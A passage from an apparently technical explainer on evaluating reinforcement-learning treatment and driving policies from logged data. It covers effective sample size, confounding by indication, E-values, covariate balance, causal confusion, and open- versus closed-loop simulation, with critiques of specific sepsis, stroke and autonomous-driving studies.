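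Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, are co-authors of Gottesman's 2018 critique. They also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) with Gottesman, Johansson and others. *Guidelines* says that effective sample sizes are usually small and that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. Besides the fuller account of their methods, this is the clearest public response from members of the team. In it they concede much of the statistical criticism but defend the use of hospital records. Their 2018 paper calls such records a gold mine and argues that ignoring them would be like telling doctors not to learn from colleagues.

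That defence is reasonable, but it supports a smaller claim than the published one. The estimated gain is a reason to study the AI Clinician's recommendations further, but not good evidence that following them would halve mortality.

### Why driving logs defeat reweighting

A nine-second traffic scene with ten decisions a second has 90 steps. If a planner and the recorded driver agree at 90% of steps, about one scene in 13,000 matches throughout. A ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps, and even with 99.9% agreement, only about one trip in 400 matches throughout.

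Steering and acceleration are continuous, so exact matches don't happen and the weights compare probability densities instead. Suppose the planner's steering varies as much as the driver's, with a normal distribution, but its average is $\delta$ standard deviations away at every step. The expected effective sample size is then roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\, e^{-\delta^2 T}$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ and $T = 90$, the factor is less than one in a billion. In a log of 200,000 scenes, one scene would carry nearly all the weight. At $\delta = 0.1$, about 41% of the log's information remains, but the planner is then so close to the human driver that there is little new to evaluate.

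Dividing each scene into fewer, longer decisions keeps more of the log usable. If the developer treats the nine seconds as six manoeuvres, 90% agreement on each manoeuvre leaves 53% of scenes. However, the evaluation then ignores how sharply the car brakes within each manoeuvre, which may cause the collision. Reweighting the log also cannot estimate the value of a manoeuvre that the fleet's planner never chose.

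Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product of importance weights, but it has to learn the value of avoiding a crash from a log that probably contains no crashes. Driving developers therefore usually test planners in closed-loop simulation, which is model-based estimation with a much more detailed model.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

The 2019 guidelines pose three questions to readers of such studies. Did the algorithm have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How much of the data actually counted? And will the policy behave as intended once it is in use? An evaluation report that lets readers answer them should contain at least the following:

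- The number of patients or scenes with non-zero weight, the effective sample size, and the share of the total weight that the largest case carries, both overall and for each vulnerable group. The report should also compare the length and severity of those cases with the whole log.
- The method for estimating the doctors' or drivers' probabilities, its accuracy at each level of severity, and the results with and without any floors, caps or blending.
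- The results from every estimator the developers tried, including those that disagree, and a note of which estimators share a fitted model.
- The same estimates for the recorded behaviour, a random policy, a policy that never treats and one that always takes the most common action, with the first checked against real outcomes.
- The value translated into deaths, injuries or collisions, so that readers can spot an impossible benefit.
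- A lower confidence bound, with an explanation of what the resampling held fixed.
- The number of policies, rewards and evaluation settings that the developers compared, and whether the final patients or scenes had any part in choosing among them.
- Separate estimates for each serious harm, or a plain statement that the log is too small to provide them.
- The exact version of the policy that the estimate describes, if the version intended for use chooses differently.

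## Checking whether confounding explains the estimated gain

All the estimators in the previous section can give wrong estimates if the log is missing a variable that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A policy can then appear to save more lives than it actually would.

### How a useless treatment can look harmful

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die whichever treatment they get. Severity is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of both the treatment and the death. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* describes the result as *confounding by indication*, where a treatment appears to cause deaths only because of the illness that led doctors to give it.

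The table shows 1,000 invented patients and a treatment that has no effect on anyone.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Within each level of severity, treated and untreated patients die at the same rate. If the log doesn't record severity, the developer sees only the bottom row, where treatment seems to double mortality. A policy of never treating anybody then has an estimated death rate of 16%, compared with 25% under the doctors, but none of that nine-point gain is real. If the treatment saved a few of the severely ill, the estimate could still favour withholding it, and those patients would die under the policy. Conservative training wouldn't prevent this, because half the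 patients went untreated, so withholding the drug is well represented in the log.

Real records show similar patterns. Among 3,163 intensive care patients with low blood pressure, *What matters during a hypotensive episode* found that the odds of dying were 2.86 times as high for those who received vasopressors. Adjusting for recorded differences reduced this only to 2.44. Either the drugs did harm or the records missed much of what made these patients sicker, and these figures can't show which. The review *Pre-emptive Circulatory Support Before Emergency Tracheal Intubation* describes two groups of trauma patients in whom vasopressors looked harmful until researchers adjusted for the patients' initial condition, which moved the estimates towards benefit.

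Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who gets the drug. *Vasopressin Versus Norepinephrine As First-Line Vasopressor Therapy for Vasoplegic Shock* compares two studies of shock after heart surgery. In the randomised trial, 15.4% of patients on vasopressin and 15.9% of those on norepinephrine died within 30 days. In the observational study, the rates were 5.9% and 1.8%, or about ten deaths on vasopressin and three on norepinephrine. Confounding is only one possible explanation for the different results, because the numbers of deaths in the observational study are small and the two studies covered different patients.

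### What has to be true

A log can reveal what a new policy would do only under three assumptions.

*Positivity*, the support requirement, means that in every kind of state, doctors sometimes gave each treatment the policy might choose. Developers can check this by counting.

*Consistency* means that the recorded treatment is the same as the one the policy would give. Broad dose levels like those in the sepsis studies can break this assumption, because the outcomes recorded for a level come from a mixture of doses. Checking the assumption requires precise definitions and a clinician who knows what happens on the ward.

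*Exchangeability* means that, among patients with the same recorded state, those who got the treatment and those who didn't would have fared equally well if all of them had received it, and equally well if none had. Suppose two patients have identical charts, but a doctor raises one patient's dose because a nurse noticed cold, blotchy skin that nobody recorded. These two patients are not exchangeable. For a sequence of decisions, the assumption has to hold at every step.

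Nobody can verify exchangeability from the log, because it concerns information the log leaves out. Reinforcement learning papers often assume it implicitly by modeling the problem as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against treating that assumption as proof that confounding is absent. It also advises against relying on agreement between estimators, since they can share the same false assumption.

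### An estimated gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) gives the most detailed public example of an apparent gain that did not last. The log covers 44,894 patients treated at 20 South Korean hospitals for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The policy chooses among six options, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depends mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

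Rhee trained the policy with conservative Q-learning, estimated its value with FQE, and subtracted the estimated value of the doctors' decisions. The estimated gain was 0.0069 (p = 0.048). After Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167, so even the larger gain is only about 0.06 points per patient. But many readers would take the p-value as good evidence that the policy was better.

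Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. A separate model predicted each patient's three-month score from 743 baseline variables that excluded treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. The new reward was the predicted score minus the actual score. It was higher for a patient predicted to score 4 who scored 3 than for one predicted to score 1 who scored 2, even though the second patient was less disabled.

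The estimates for the different rewards were as follows.

| Final reward | No deterioration penalty | Ordinary penalty | Penalty minus predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual disability | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | not reported |
| Disability relative to prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The gain was +0.0025 (p = 0.291) with the prognosis removed from both parts of the reward. To find out which part mattered, Rhee used a 2×2 factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two changes. The text describes the second change as removing the predicted risk from the deterioration penalty, but the reported effects match the first two columns of the table, where the second change is adding the penalty itself.

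Changing the final reward alone cut the estimate by 0.0167, from +0.0101 to −0.0065. That is 218.6% of the net fall of 0.0076 to the final figure, so Rhee concludes that prognosis in the final reward more than accounts for the apparent gain. The percentage is less precise than it looks. A policy learned from the same log looked significantly better than the doctors under one reward and significantly worse under another, which is a good reason to distrust both results.

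Subtracting a prediction based on the patient's initial condition shifts the value of any two policies by the same amount, so the true difference between them should not change. If the *estimated* difference shrinks, part of the original estimate probably reflected variation in severity rather than an effect of treatment. This error could have arisen because FQE's network fitted the data badly, or because the policy's state contained only 421 variables.

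Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, though its cause is ordinary confounding by indication. The test is useful because a developer can run it on any log that describes patients before treatment.

Rhee says the final reward in this version of the test also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward. Part of the drop in the estimated gain may therefore come from the different goal or policy. The prediction may also have absorbed some real benefit. Rhee puts this at no more than 27%, and correcting for the full 27% would raise the +0.0033 estimate to about +0.0045. The 95% interval around the final estimate of +0.0025 runs from −0.002 to +0.007, so it just includes the first estimate of +0.0069. There is no longer evidence of a gain, but a small gain remains possible.

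Other analyses gave mostly similar results. When disability was measured after one year, in 35,744 patients, the correction reduced the estimated gain from +0.0133 to −0.0004. An analysis without reinforcement learning compared patients who did and didn't receive statins, and the same correction reduced its estimated benefit by 75%. A direct analysis of recurrent ischaemic strokes found no significant reduction with any of the treatments compared.

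From this experience Rhee derives a six-step checklist:

1. Report FQE, and don't rely on the values learned in training if they are at least twice as high.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gain.
4. Remove the predicted prognosis from the reward and estimate the gain again.
5. Repeat the comparison with methods from outside reinforcement learning.
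6. Check whether the result is stable across subgroups.

Rhee's own study fails the second step because its effective sample size is 0.21%, or about 94 patients. The first step isn't enough by itself, since FQE produced the misleading gains. The fourth step is the most useful addition to earlier advice. The AI Clinician paper and two later studies that Rhee reviewed report neither this step nor FQE.

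The checklist comes from one registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere. The study is also a weak test of sequential treatment, because it has only two decision steps and 98.3% of the state variables barely change between them. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical AI company. Outside researchers need permission to use the patient data.

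### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The third step of the checklist uses the *E-value*. This is the smallest risk ratio that would have to link an unrecorded factor to both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded variables, to explain away a result completely. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the invented table, the risk ratio is 34/16, or about 2.1, which gives an E-value of 3.7. Severely ill patients are four times as likely to die as mildly ill ones, and severe illness is four times as common among the treated, so both associations exceed the E-value. An E-value of 3.7 therefore doesn't rule out confounding in intensive care, where severity can easily be this strongly associated with treatment and death.

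Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which would suggest that hidden confounding is very unlikely to explain the gain. That is implausible for a difference of 0.06 points on a disability scale. Rhee obtained a risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, so the E-value reflects the precision of the estimate rather than the size of the effect. The E-value is 18, 36 or 302 depending on how many of 15 overlapping estimates count as independent.

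A common conversion for continuous outcomes divides the gain by the standard deviation between patients instead. With the registry's standard deviation of 1.7 points, it gives an E-value of about 1.2, so a very weak confounder would be enough to explain the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the paper's conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high.

Even a properly calculated E-value covers only unrecorded confounders. It assumes the analysis handled the recorded variables correctly, and it doesn't account for a badly fitted value model, a missing follow-up score or a reward that measures the wrong thing.

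*Sensitivity bounds* start from the other end. The developer assumes a limit on the strength of hidden confounding and calculates the range of results that are consistent with it. If the factor can be at most $a$ times as common in one treatment group as in the other, and can multiply the risk of death by at most $b$, it can distort a risk ratio by a factor of up to

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

With both limits at 2, the factor is 1.33, and the true risk ratio in the invented example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.8. With both at 4, the range is 0.93 to 4.9, which includes a risk ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

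*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow range as a reason to trust an estimate, but this holds only if the assumed limit on hidden confounding is high enough, and developers can't determine that limit from the log. They can at least measure how strongly a recorded variable such as blood pressure confounds the result, then assume that an unrecorded variable confounds it equally strongly. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cautious rule under which developers act on the policy only when the lower end of the range is above a threshold set in advance.

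Long sequences make the ranges much wider, because small distortions in the doctors' estimated probabilities multiply across steps. A range that allows for this often includes both a large benefit and serious harm.

### Do the compared patients look alike?

*Covariate balance* checks the weights by testing whether, after weighting, patients who received different treatments have the same average age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics, as they should. In the invented table, 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients. Each patient's weight is one divided by the probability of receiving the treatment they received, so a mildly ill treated patient counts as 5 patients and a severely ill treated patient as 1.25. After weighting, half of each group is severely ill, and both groups have a death rate of 25%.

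In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied this check to the AI Clinician's version of the sepsis problem. They trained a model to predict the doctors' choices, turned its predictions into weights, and compared patients who had received different sequences of doses. On patients kept out of training, weighting improved the balance for only the first two steps. At later steps, the weights grew so extreme that some variances became too large for the computer to store.

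The usual ways of handling extreme weights are to cap them or divide them by their total. Over long sequences, both methods ended up weighting all the patients in the comparison equally, so the balance they appeared to preserve for the whole record was falsely reassuring.

Spear and colleagues offer two interpretations. The published sepsis studies may be biased, because of hidden confounding or a poor model of the doctors' choices, or the balance check may be too noisy to be informative about long sequences. Either way, they argue, nobody can conclude that these studies are statistically sound.

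Their results give some support to the second reading. With 25 dose combinations, there are 625 possible treatment sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three. When they considered only the five fluid levels, balance improved for four steps, at which point there are also 625 sequences. So the check may have too few patients per sequence. Cutting the training data to the size of the test data also reduced the number of improved steps from three to two. But the model for fluids alone predicted doctors' choices better, which could explain part of the difference.

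The team also misapplies one of the check's criteria, the conventional limit of 0.25 on standardised differences. It divides each difference by its standard error instead of the standard deviation between patients. Even perfectly balanced groups would average about 0.8 on that measure by chance, so failing this criterion is little evidence of imbalance.

The other problem is that treatment changes the patients. If vasopressors raise blood pressure, patients who received them for three steps should have higher blood pressure at the fourth, even if the weights are perfect. A fairer check would compare patients who had the same earlier treatment but whose doctors chose differently at the fourth step.

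The analysis therefore leaves developers of learned sepsis policies without evidence of balance over a whole record, though it doesn't establish that the policies are confounded. Spear and colleagues propose research directions other than policy learning, including better diagnostics for hidden confounding. That priority is sensible for long treatment sequences, where a new algorithm would face the same problem, but less convincing for decisions over one or two steps, where existing checks still work.

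Cheng, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, report better balance on sepsis records, but they use an easier test. They group 48 hours of treatment into three stages and, at each stage, compare patients whose doses matched their policy's recommendation with everyone else. They divide the differences between the groups by the usual standard deviation, and a common limit for good balance on that scale is 0.1.

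| Stage | Largest difference before weighting | After weighting | Estimated change in survival when doses matched (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.257 | 0.098 | +6.9 points (+1.8 to +11.5) |
| Middle | 0.657 | 0.397 | −3.4 points (−15.0 to +7.6) |
| Late | 0.223 | 0.107 | +2.2 points (−1.6 to +6.0) |

The first stage passes, the second clearly fails and the third narrowly fails. This doesn't contradict Spear and colleagues, who also found better balance early on. Cheng and colleagues call the early survival difference exploratory, and it warrants caution. They averaged measurements over the same hours in which patients received the treatment, so the "starting" condition may already include the drug's effects. They also kept only patients with at least eight recorded steps.

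Good balance shows only that the groups are similar on recorded variables, so Spear and colleagues overstate their check when they describe it as a test for hidden confounding. Groups can match perfectly on age and blood pressure but differ in frailty that nobody recorded. *Current real-life use of vasopressors and inotropes in cardiogenic shock* notes the same limitation for its finding that patients on adrenaline died more often.

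### Negative controls and target trials

A *negative control* repeats the analysis where the true effect must be zero. For example, developers could omit from the state one measure of severity taken before the first decision, then estimate the policy's "effect" on it. No policy can change the past, so a clear effect means the estimate mixes differences in severity with the effect of treatment. Developers could also test a treatment that can't plausibly affect survival, such as lubricating eye ointment. If the ointment appears to increase deaths, the adjustment for severity has failed.

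Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a hidden factor may influence vasopressor doses without influencing who gets eye ointment. The control may also be too rare for an error to show up.

Developers can also test their method on a treatment whose benefit trials have already established. If the method gets that effect wrong, they can't rely on it for treatments with unknown effects in the same data. In Rhee's registry, anticoagulants, which prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), appeared to increase recurrent strokes in these patients by one percentage point (p = 0.019). Rhee attributes this result to confounding by indication, because the treated patients had suffered more severe strokes and only 527 patients went untreated.

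*Target trial emulation* addresses a different set of mistakes. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, when follow-up starts, which treatments they compare and what counts as the outcome, and then follow that plan as closely as the records allow. This would expose exclusions that depend on later events, such as dropping patients without eight recorded steps. Spear and colleagues found that none of the studies they cite on learning treatment for sepsis and ventilation used this method.

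Emulating a trial doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* assigned patients to treatments based on what they received in the first three hours, but counted survival from the start. Anyone who died before getting a second drug was therefore counted as a death on the first drug alone. When the researchers counted survival from three hours onward, a key estimate shrank from −10.87 to −8.80 percentage points. They also acknowledge that emulating a trial can't remove confounding from changes in severity after the start. Doctors adjust treatment in response to those changes, but the comparison is balanced only at time zero.

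Some researchers look for variation in treatment that is close to random. Rhee tried using each hospital's general preference for anticoagulants, assuming patients don't choose a hospital for its prescribing habits. But hospitals that prescribed more also differed in other ways, with imbalances in 10 of 28 checks, so the comparison was uninformative.

### Braking because the brake light is on

In driving, a model can learn a by-product of a decision instead of its cause. Suppose the recorded camera images include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A model trained to imitate the driver from these images can predict the next action very well by braking whenever the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a hazard on the road caused both the braking and the light. When the model drives, the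 light stays off until the model brakes, so the light cannot prompt it to start braking.

This error is called *causal confusion*, and because of it, giving a model more information can make it drive worse. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) attributes this result to de Haan and colleagues. Removing the dashboard from the images doesn't solve the problem. The car's recent speed carries much the same information, since a car that was slowing a moment ago is usually still slowing. Adding a reward may not help either if the log has hardly any cases in which a hazard appeared and the driver failed to brake.

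Open-loop tests can miss the error because the light and the hazard nearly always appear together in a recorded trip. In a simulator, the tester can keep the pedestrian in the road with the light off, then remove the pedestrian and switch the light on. A planner that brakes only in the second case has learned the wrong cue. Testers can also change the recorded speed history without changing the road scene, or let the planner drive and see whether it ever starts to brake.

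*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes similar remedies. ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model, randomly hid the car's past motion during training so the model couldn't depend on it. Another system, RAD, trains in closed loop inside reconstructed scenes, where following the wrong cue has consequences. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls such shortcuts an open problem, and notes that better driving scores don't show whether models that also process language reason about causes or have found new shortcuts.

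### When the driver saw something the sensors missed

The problem is harder when the log doesn't record the real cause. Suppose human drivers pass a row of parked cars 1,000 times. On 50 of these passes, the driver glimpses a child between two cars, where the sensors can't see, and brakes. On the other 950, the driver keeps the same speed. Nobody is hurt on any of the 1,000 passes.

The log then contains 50 slowdowns with no recorded reason and 950 fast passes without a collision. If the reward favours progress, an offline algorithm will estimate that slowing down here loses reward and prevents nothing. Its policy will keep its speed on all 1,000 passes, including the 50 with a child. This is the same error as in the hospital table. The drivers slowed when the danger was high, so the log makes fast passes look safer than they would be for a policy that can't detect the child.

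Replaying these trips in a simulator won't reveal the danger, because the simulated scene comes from the sensor data and has no child in it. The car can pass at any speed without hitting anyone. A tester can switch a brake light on or off because the simulator represents it, but can't add or remove a cause without knowing it exists.

Developers can look for signs of confounding by listing the moments when drivers braked and nothing in the recorded scene explains it, then asking the drivers why. Extra cameras or microphones may record some of these hidden causes. Hidden causes are less of a problem in logs from driverless cars, since a planner can react only to its inputs and the fleet can store all of them, but this advantage disappears whenever a human takes over.

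Engineers can also place hidden children in the simulator by hand. They have to decide how often and where a child appears, and the log contains no direct record of either.

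## Testing the policy in simulation

A simulator shows the consequences of a policy's own choices without putting anyone at risk. It has to supply everything that is missing from the log, such as how another driver would have reacted or how a patient would have responded to a different dose. The test result therefore depends on these additions as well as on the policy.

### From a recorded drive to a test

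The easiest test to run is *open-loop*. At each recorded moment, the policy proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The test then moves on to the next recorded moment, so a bad choice doesn't affect the situations the policy faces later.

In *log replay*, the simulated car follows the policy's path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The nuPlan benchmark offers this mode as well as one with reactive traffic. In NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, the policy proposes a single four-second path, and the software replays the traffic and checks the path for collisions, leaving the road, close calls, comfort and progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still classifies this as open-loop because the policy never has to deal with the results of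 its path. NAVSIM's second version adds checks for red lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and it doesn't penalize a violation if the human driver committed the same one.

Developers make the traffic react by replacing the recorded road users with models. In the simplest models, a car stays in its lane and brakes or accelerates to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so it never cuts in. Learned models imitate recorded drivers, including any mistakes in the log. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for these models. Each model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene and scores well if what really happened looks typical of those versions.

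A policy that works from camera images also needs images of the road from wherever its own choices take it. With a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, developers can rebuild a recorded scene as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs and then draw the view from a new position. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, checked such images by giving three driving models both the real and the re-rendered views from the recorded positions. The models' prediction errors were nearly the same on both. This is weaker evidence about views from other positions, and the team discarded simulated drives that strayed too far from the recorded path.

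### One cut-in, four results

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Another car, 8 metres ahead in the next lane and travelling at 15 metres per second, starts to pull in front of it. The first car's human driver brakes at once, at 2 m/s², and ends up just under 2 metres behind the other car. The policy under test waits one second and then brakes at 3 m/s². The table shows how the policy performs in four tests of this invented event.

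| Test | Silver car | What the policy receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | as recorded | recorded positions | average error of 1.1 m over two seconds |
| Log replay | as recorded | simulated positions | collision at 2.6 m/s |
| Reactive traffic | accelerates at 2 m/s² after one second | simulated positions | no contact, 0.5 m to spare |
| Reactive traffic with re-rendered camera | accelerates at 2 m/s² after one second | images in which it notices the silver car 0.3 seconds later | collision at 1.9 m/s |

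The open-loop error is typical of published planners, and a policy that braked harder than the human could have the same error. Log replay may be too harsh, because a real driver might notice the car closing in and speed up, but the reactive test may be too lenient, because a real driver might not have checked the mirror. In the last test, the policy may be slow to recognise a car at close range, or the renderer may have blurred the car. The log has no real images from that close to check against, because the human driver braked.

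Testers learn more by simulating a range of reactions from the silver car than by choosing one. In this example, the policy that receives exact positions avoids contact only if the silver car accelerates at about 1.2 m/s² or more. The developers can then look for evidence of how often real drivers accelerate that much.

### Why open-loop error is a poor guide

Suppose a planner steers 3 cm too far left every half second. In an open-loop test, each prediction starts from the human driver's position, so the error stays at 3 cm. In a closed-loop test, if the planner doesn't correct the errors, they add up to 1.2 metres after 20 seconds, which may put the car out of its lane.

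Distance from the recorded path also doesn't measure consequences. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) points out that moving into the left or right lane can be equally far from that path, even when another car occupies one of those lanes. Recorded driving is also mostly uneventful, so in the average, thousands of easy moments outweigh the few that matter. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, even though its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration and it had no way to detect pedestrians.

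Aich and colleagues tested 82 versions of one driving model in CARLA, a driving simulator, to measure how well offline metrics predict closed-loop results. The versions differed in their inputs, network size and amount of training. In some versions, the team also switched off 10% to 30% of the network at random during the test to widen the range of driving quality. Each version drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The main measure of performance was CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

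Two metrics that had predicted success in earlier, simpler tests did badly. One counts how often the policy's steering direction (left, straight or right) differs from the human driver's, and its correlation with the Driving Score was 0.22. The other counts steering errors larger than 10% of the human's steering angle, and its correlation was 0.56. The best existing offline metric reached 0.61.

The team's own metric gives more weight to errors made when the model is unsure. They run the model several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off, and take the variance $u$ of its answers as a measure of uncertainty. The metric is then

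$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{k} \beta_k\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,u(o)^{\kappa}\,\mathcal{L}_k\big(a,\pi(o)\big)\right]$$

where $o$ is the input, $a$ is the human's action, each $\mathcal{L}_k$ is an ordinary error measure, and $\kappa$ and $\beta_k$ are weights that the team tuned. The correlation rose to 0.69, or to 0.80 when several separately trained models supplied the uncertainty.

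A correlation of 0.69 accounts for just under half of the variation in the Driving Score. If the team tuned the weights on the same 82 versions, even that figure is too high. All the versions also share one basic design, so the result may not apply to other planners. The metric would not detect a planner that makes wrong decisions with high confidence, such as one that has learned to brake only when the brake light is on.

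Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with small physical vehicles. Their metric did best in a controlled indoor setting with traffic lights and moving toys. On a pedestrian plaza, where a modified radio-controlled car had to make five turns and deal with three pedestrians, the metric predicted success best but came second to a plain average of action errors in predicting the driving score. They leave tests on full-size cars to future work.

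### Better metrics that still don't measure safety

Wang and colleagues, at Bosch, instead used published results to compare different planners' open-loop scores with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 220 short routes and reactive traffic. For seven planners, they report a correlation of −0.36 between the open-loop distance error and the closed-loop Driving Score, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

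NAVSIM's score did much better. It combines its checks as

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Across eight planners, the rank correlation with the Driving Score was 0.90. This seems to conflict with Aich and colleagues, who found that the same kind of score predicted results in CARLA less well than their own metric. But ranking eight different designs, some far better than others, is an easier task than ranking 82 variants of one design.

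A more serious problem is that, of the four parts of the score with reported correlations, progress correlated most strongly with the Driving Score (0.83) and collision avoidance least (0.45). One reason is that the planners' collision scores barely differed, all lying between 97.8 and 99.5. Another is that the Driving Score rewards completing the route. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score for that route, so a planner that completes ten routes and hits a pedestrian on one of them averages 95, while a planner that hits nobody but completes only 90% of each route scores 90.

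The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for slow, overly cautious driving, but their own data don't fit that explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two planners that beat it on Bench2Drive, and the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately from the Driving Score. A safety assessment should therefore use collisions, classified by type and severity, and keep the combined scores for comparing research systems.

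### Improving a policy inside the simulator

Lin and colleagues used re-rendered scenes to improve driving models that had learned by imitation. They took each model's proposed paths, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, shortened some and added noise, then ran the altered paths in the simulator. They used these simulated drives to train two additions. One generates corrections to the original model's path. The other estimates the long-term value of each corrected path, based on following the route, staying near the lane, avoiding collisions and keeping to a suitable speed. While driving, the system generates 20 candidate paths and follows the one with the highest estimated value.

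In one test, a silver car cuts in from the right. The original model fails to yield, but the adapted one brakes in time. The table shows scores for three driving models in the ten safety-critical scenes, which are designed so that other vehicles create danger. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Driving model | Route completed | Collision avoidance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
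| UniAD, original | 11.4 | 76.2 | 4.5 |
| UniAD, adapted | 95.1 | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| VAD, original | 25.4 | 77.0 | 16.0 |
| VAD, adapted | 96.6 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| LTF, original | 35.1 | 80.9 | 24.2 |
| LTF, adapted | 87.3 | 72.0 | 56.3 |

The overall scores rose sharply, but nearly all the gain came from driving further. Collision avoidance barely changed for two models and got worse for the third. Driving further does reflect some improvement in safety, because a serious collision ends the run, and a model that completes 95% of its routes has avoided most serious collisions. The collision figures are also hard to interpret because, as Lin and colleagues explain, the simulator gets the outlines of vehicles slightly wrong and reports some collisions that didn't happen.

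Ordinary scenes tested collision avoidance even less. In 70 unseen scenes from Boston, removing the collision term from the value estimate changed the overall score from 60.9 to 60.8. A developer who tested only on those scenes might conclude that the term was unnecessary.

### Simulated takeovers and reconstructed crashes

Before removing the safety driver, a developer needs to know what the driver has been preventing. When the driver takes over, the log records what the driver did next but not what the software would have done. The developer can restart the scene in a simulator at the moment of the takeover, leave the software in control, and see whether the car hits anything. To do this, the developer also has to make assumptions about how other road users would have responded.

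*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 contacts with other road users or objects during Waymo's driving around Phoenix, most of it with a safety driver. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have followed without a takeover. Counting only the real contacts would have missed more than half of the total. None of the 47 looked likely to cause severe injuries, though for the simulated ones that judgement depends on Waymo's own models.

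The method covers only situations in which the safety driver intervened. If the driver missed a danger and the car avoided a crash by luck, there was no takeover to record, so developers also have to search the log for near misses.

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and it avoided every crash. In 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% turned out the same.

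The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because software can remove the cause of many fatal crashes just by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. The second is a better test of skill, but in every case in the sample human driving ended in a death, so the software could hardly do worse. New kinds of crashes would come from situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't, and the sample contains none of these. Waymo also carried out both studies on its own system. The results support the claim that the software would prevent many of the fatal crashes that happen now, but they can't show how many new ones it would cause.

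### Closed-loop tests on simulated patients

Medicine has no equivalent of log replay, because a patient's next blood pressure depends directly on the treatment. Developers need a model of the patient from the start.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds such models from intensive care records of patients with sepsis. Each model uses simple equations to describe how oxygen, lactate, urine output and other measurements influence one another, and a neural network to learn the rest from one patient's record. Given the patient's current condition and a treatment of oxygen, vasopressors and fluid, the model predicts the patient's condition after a specified length of time.

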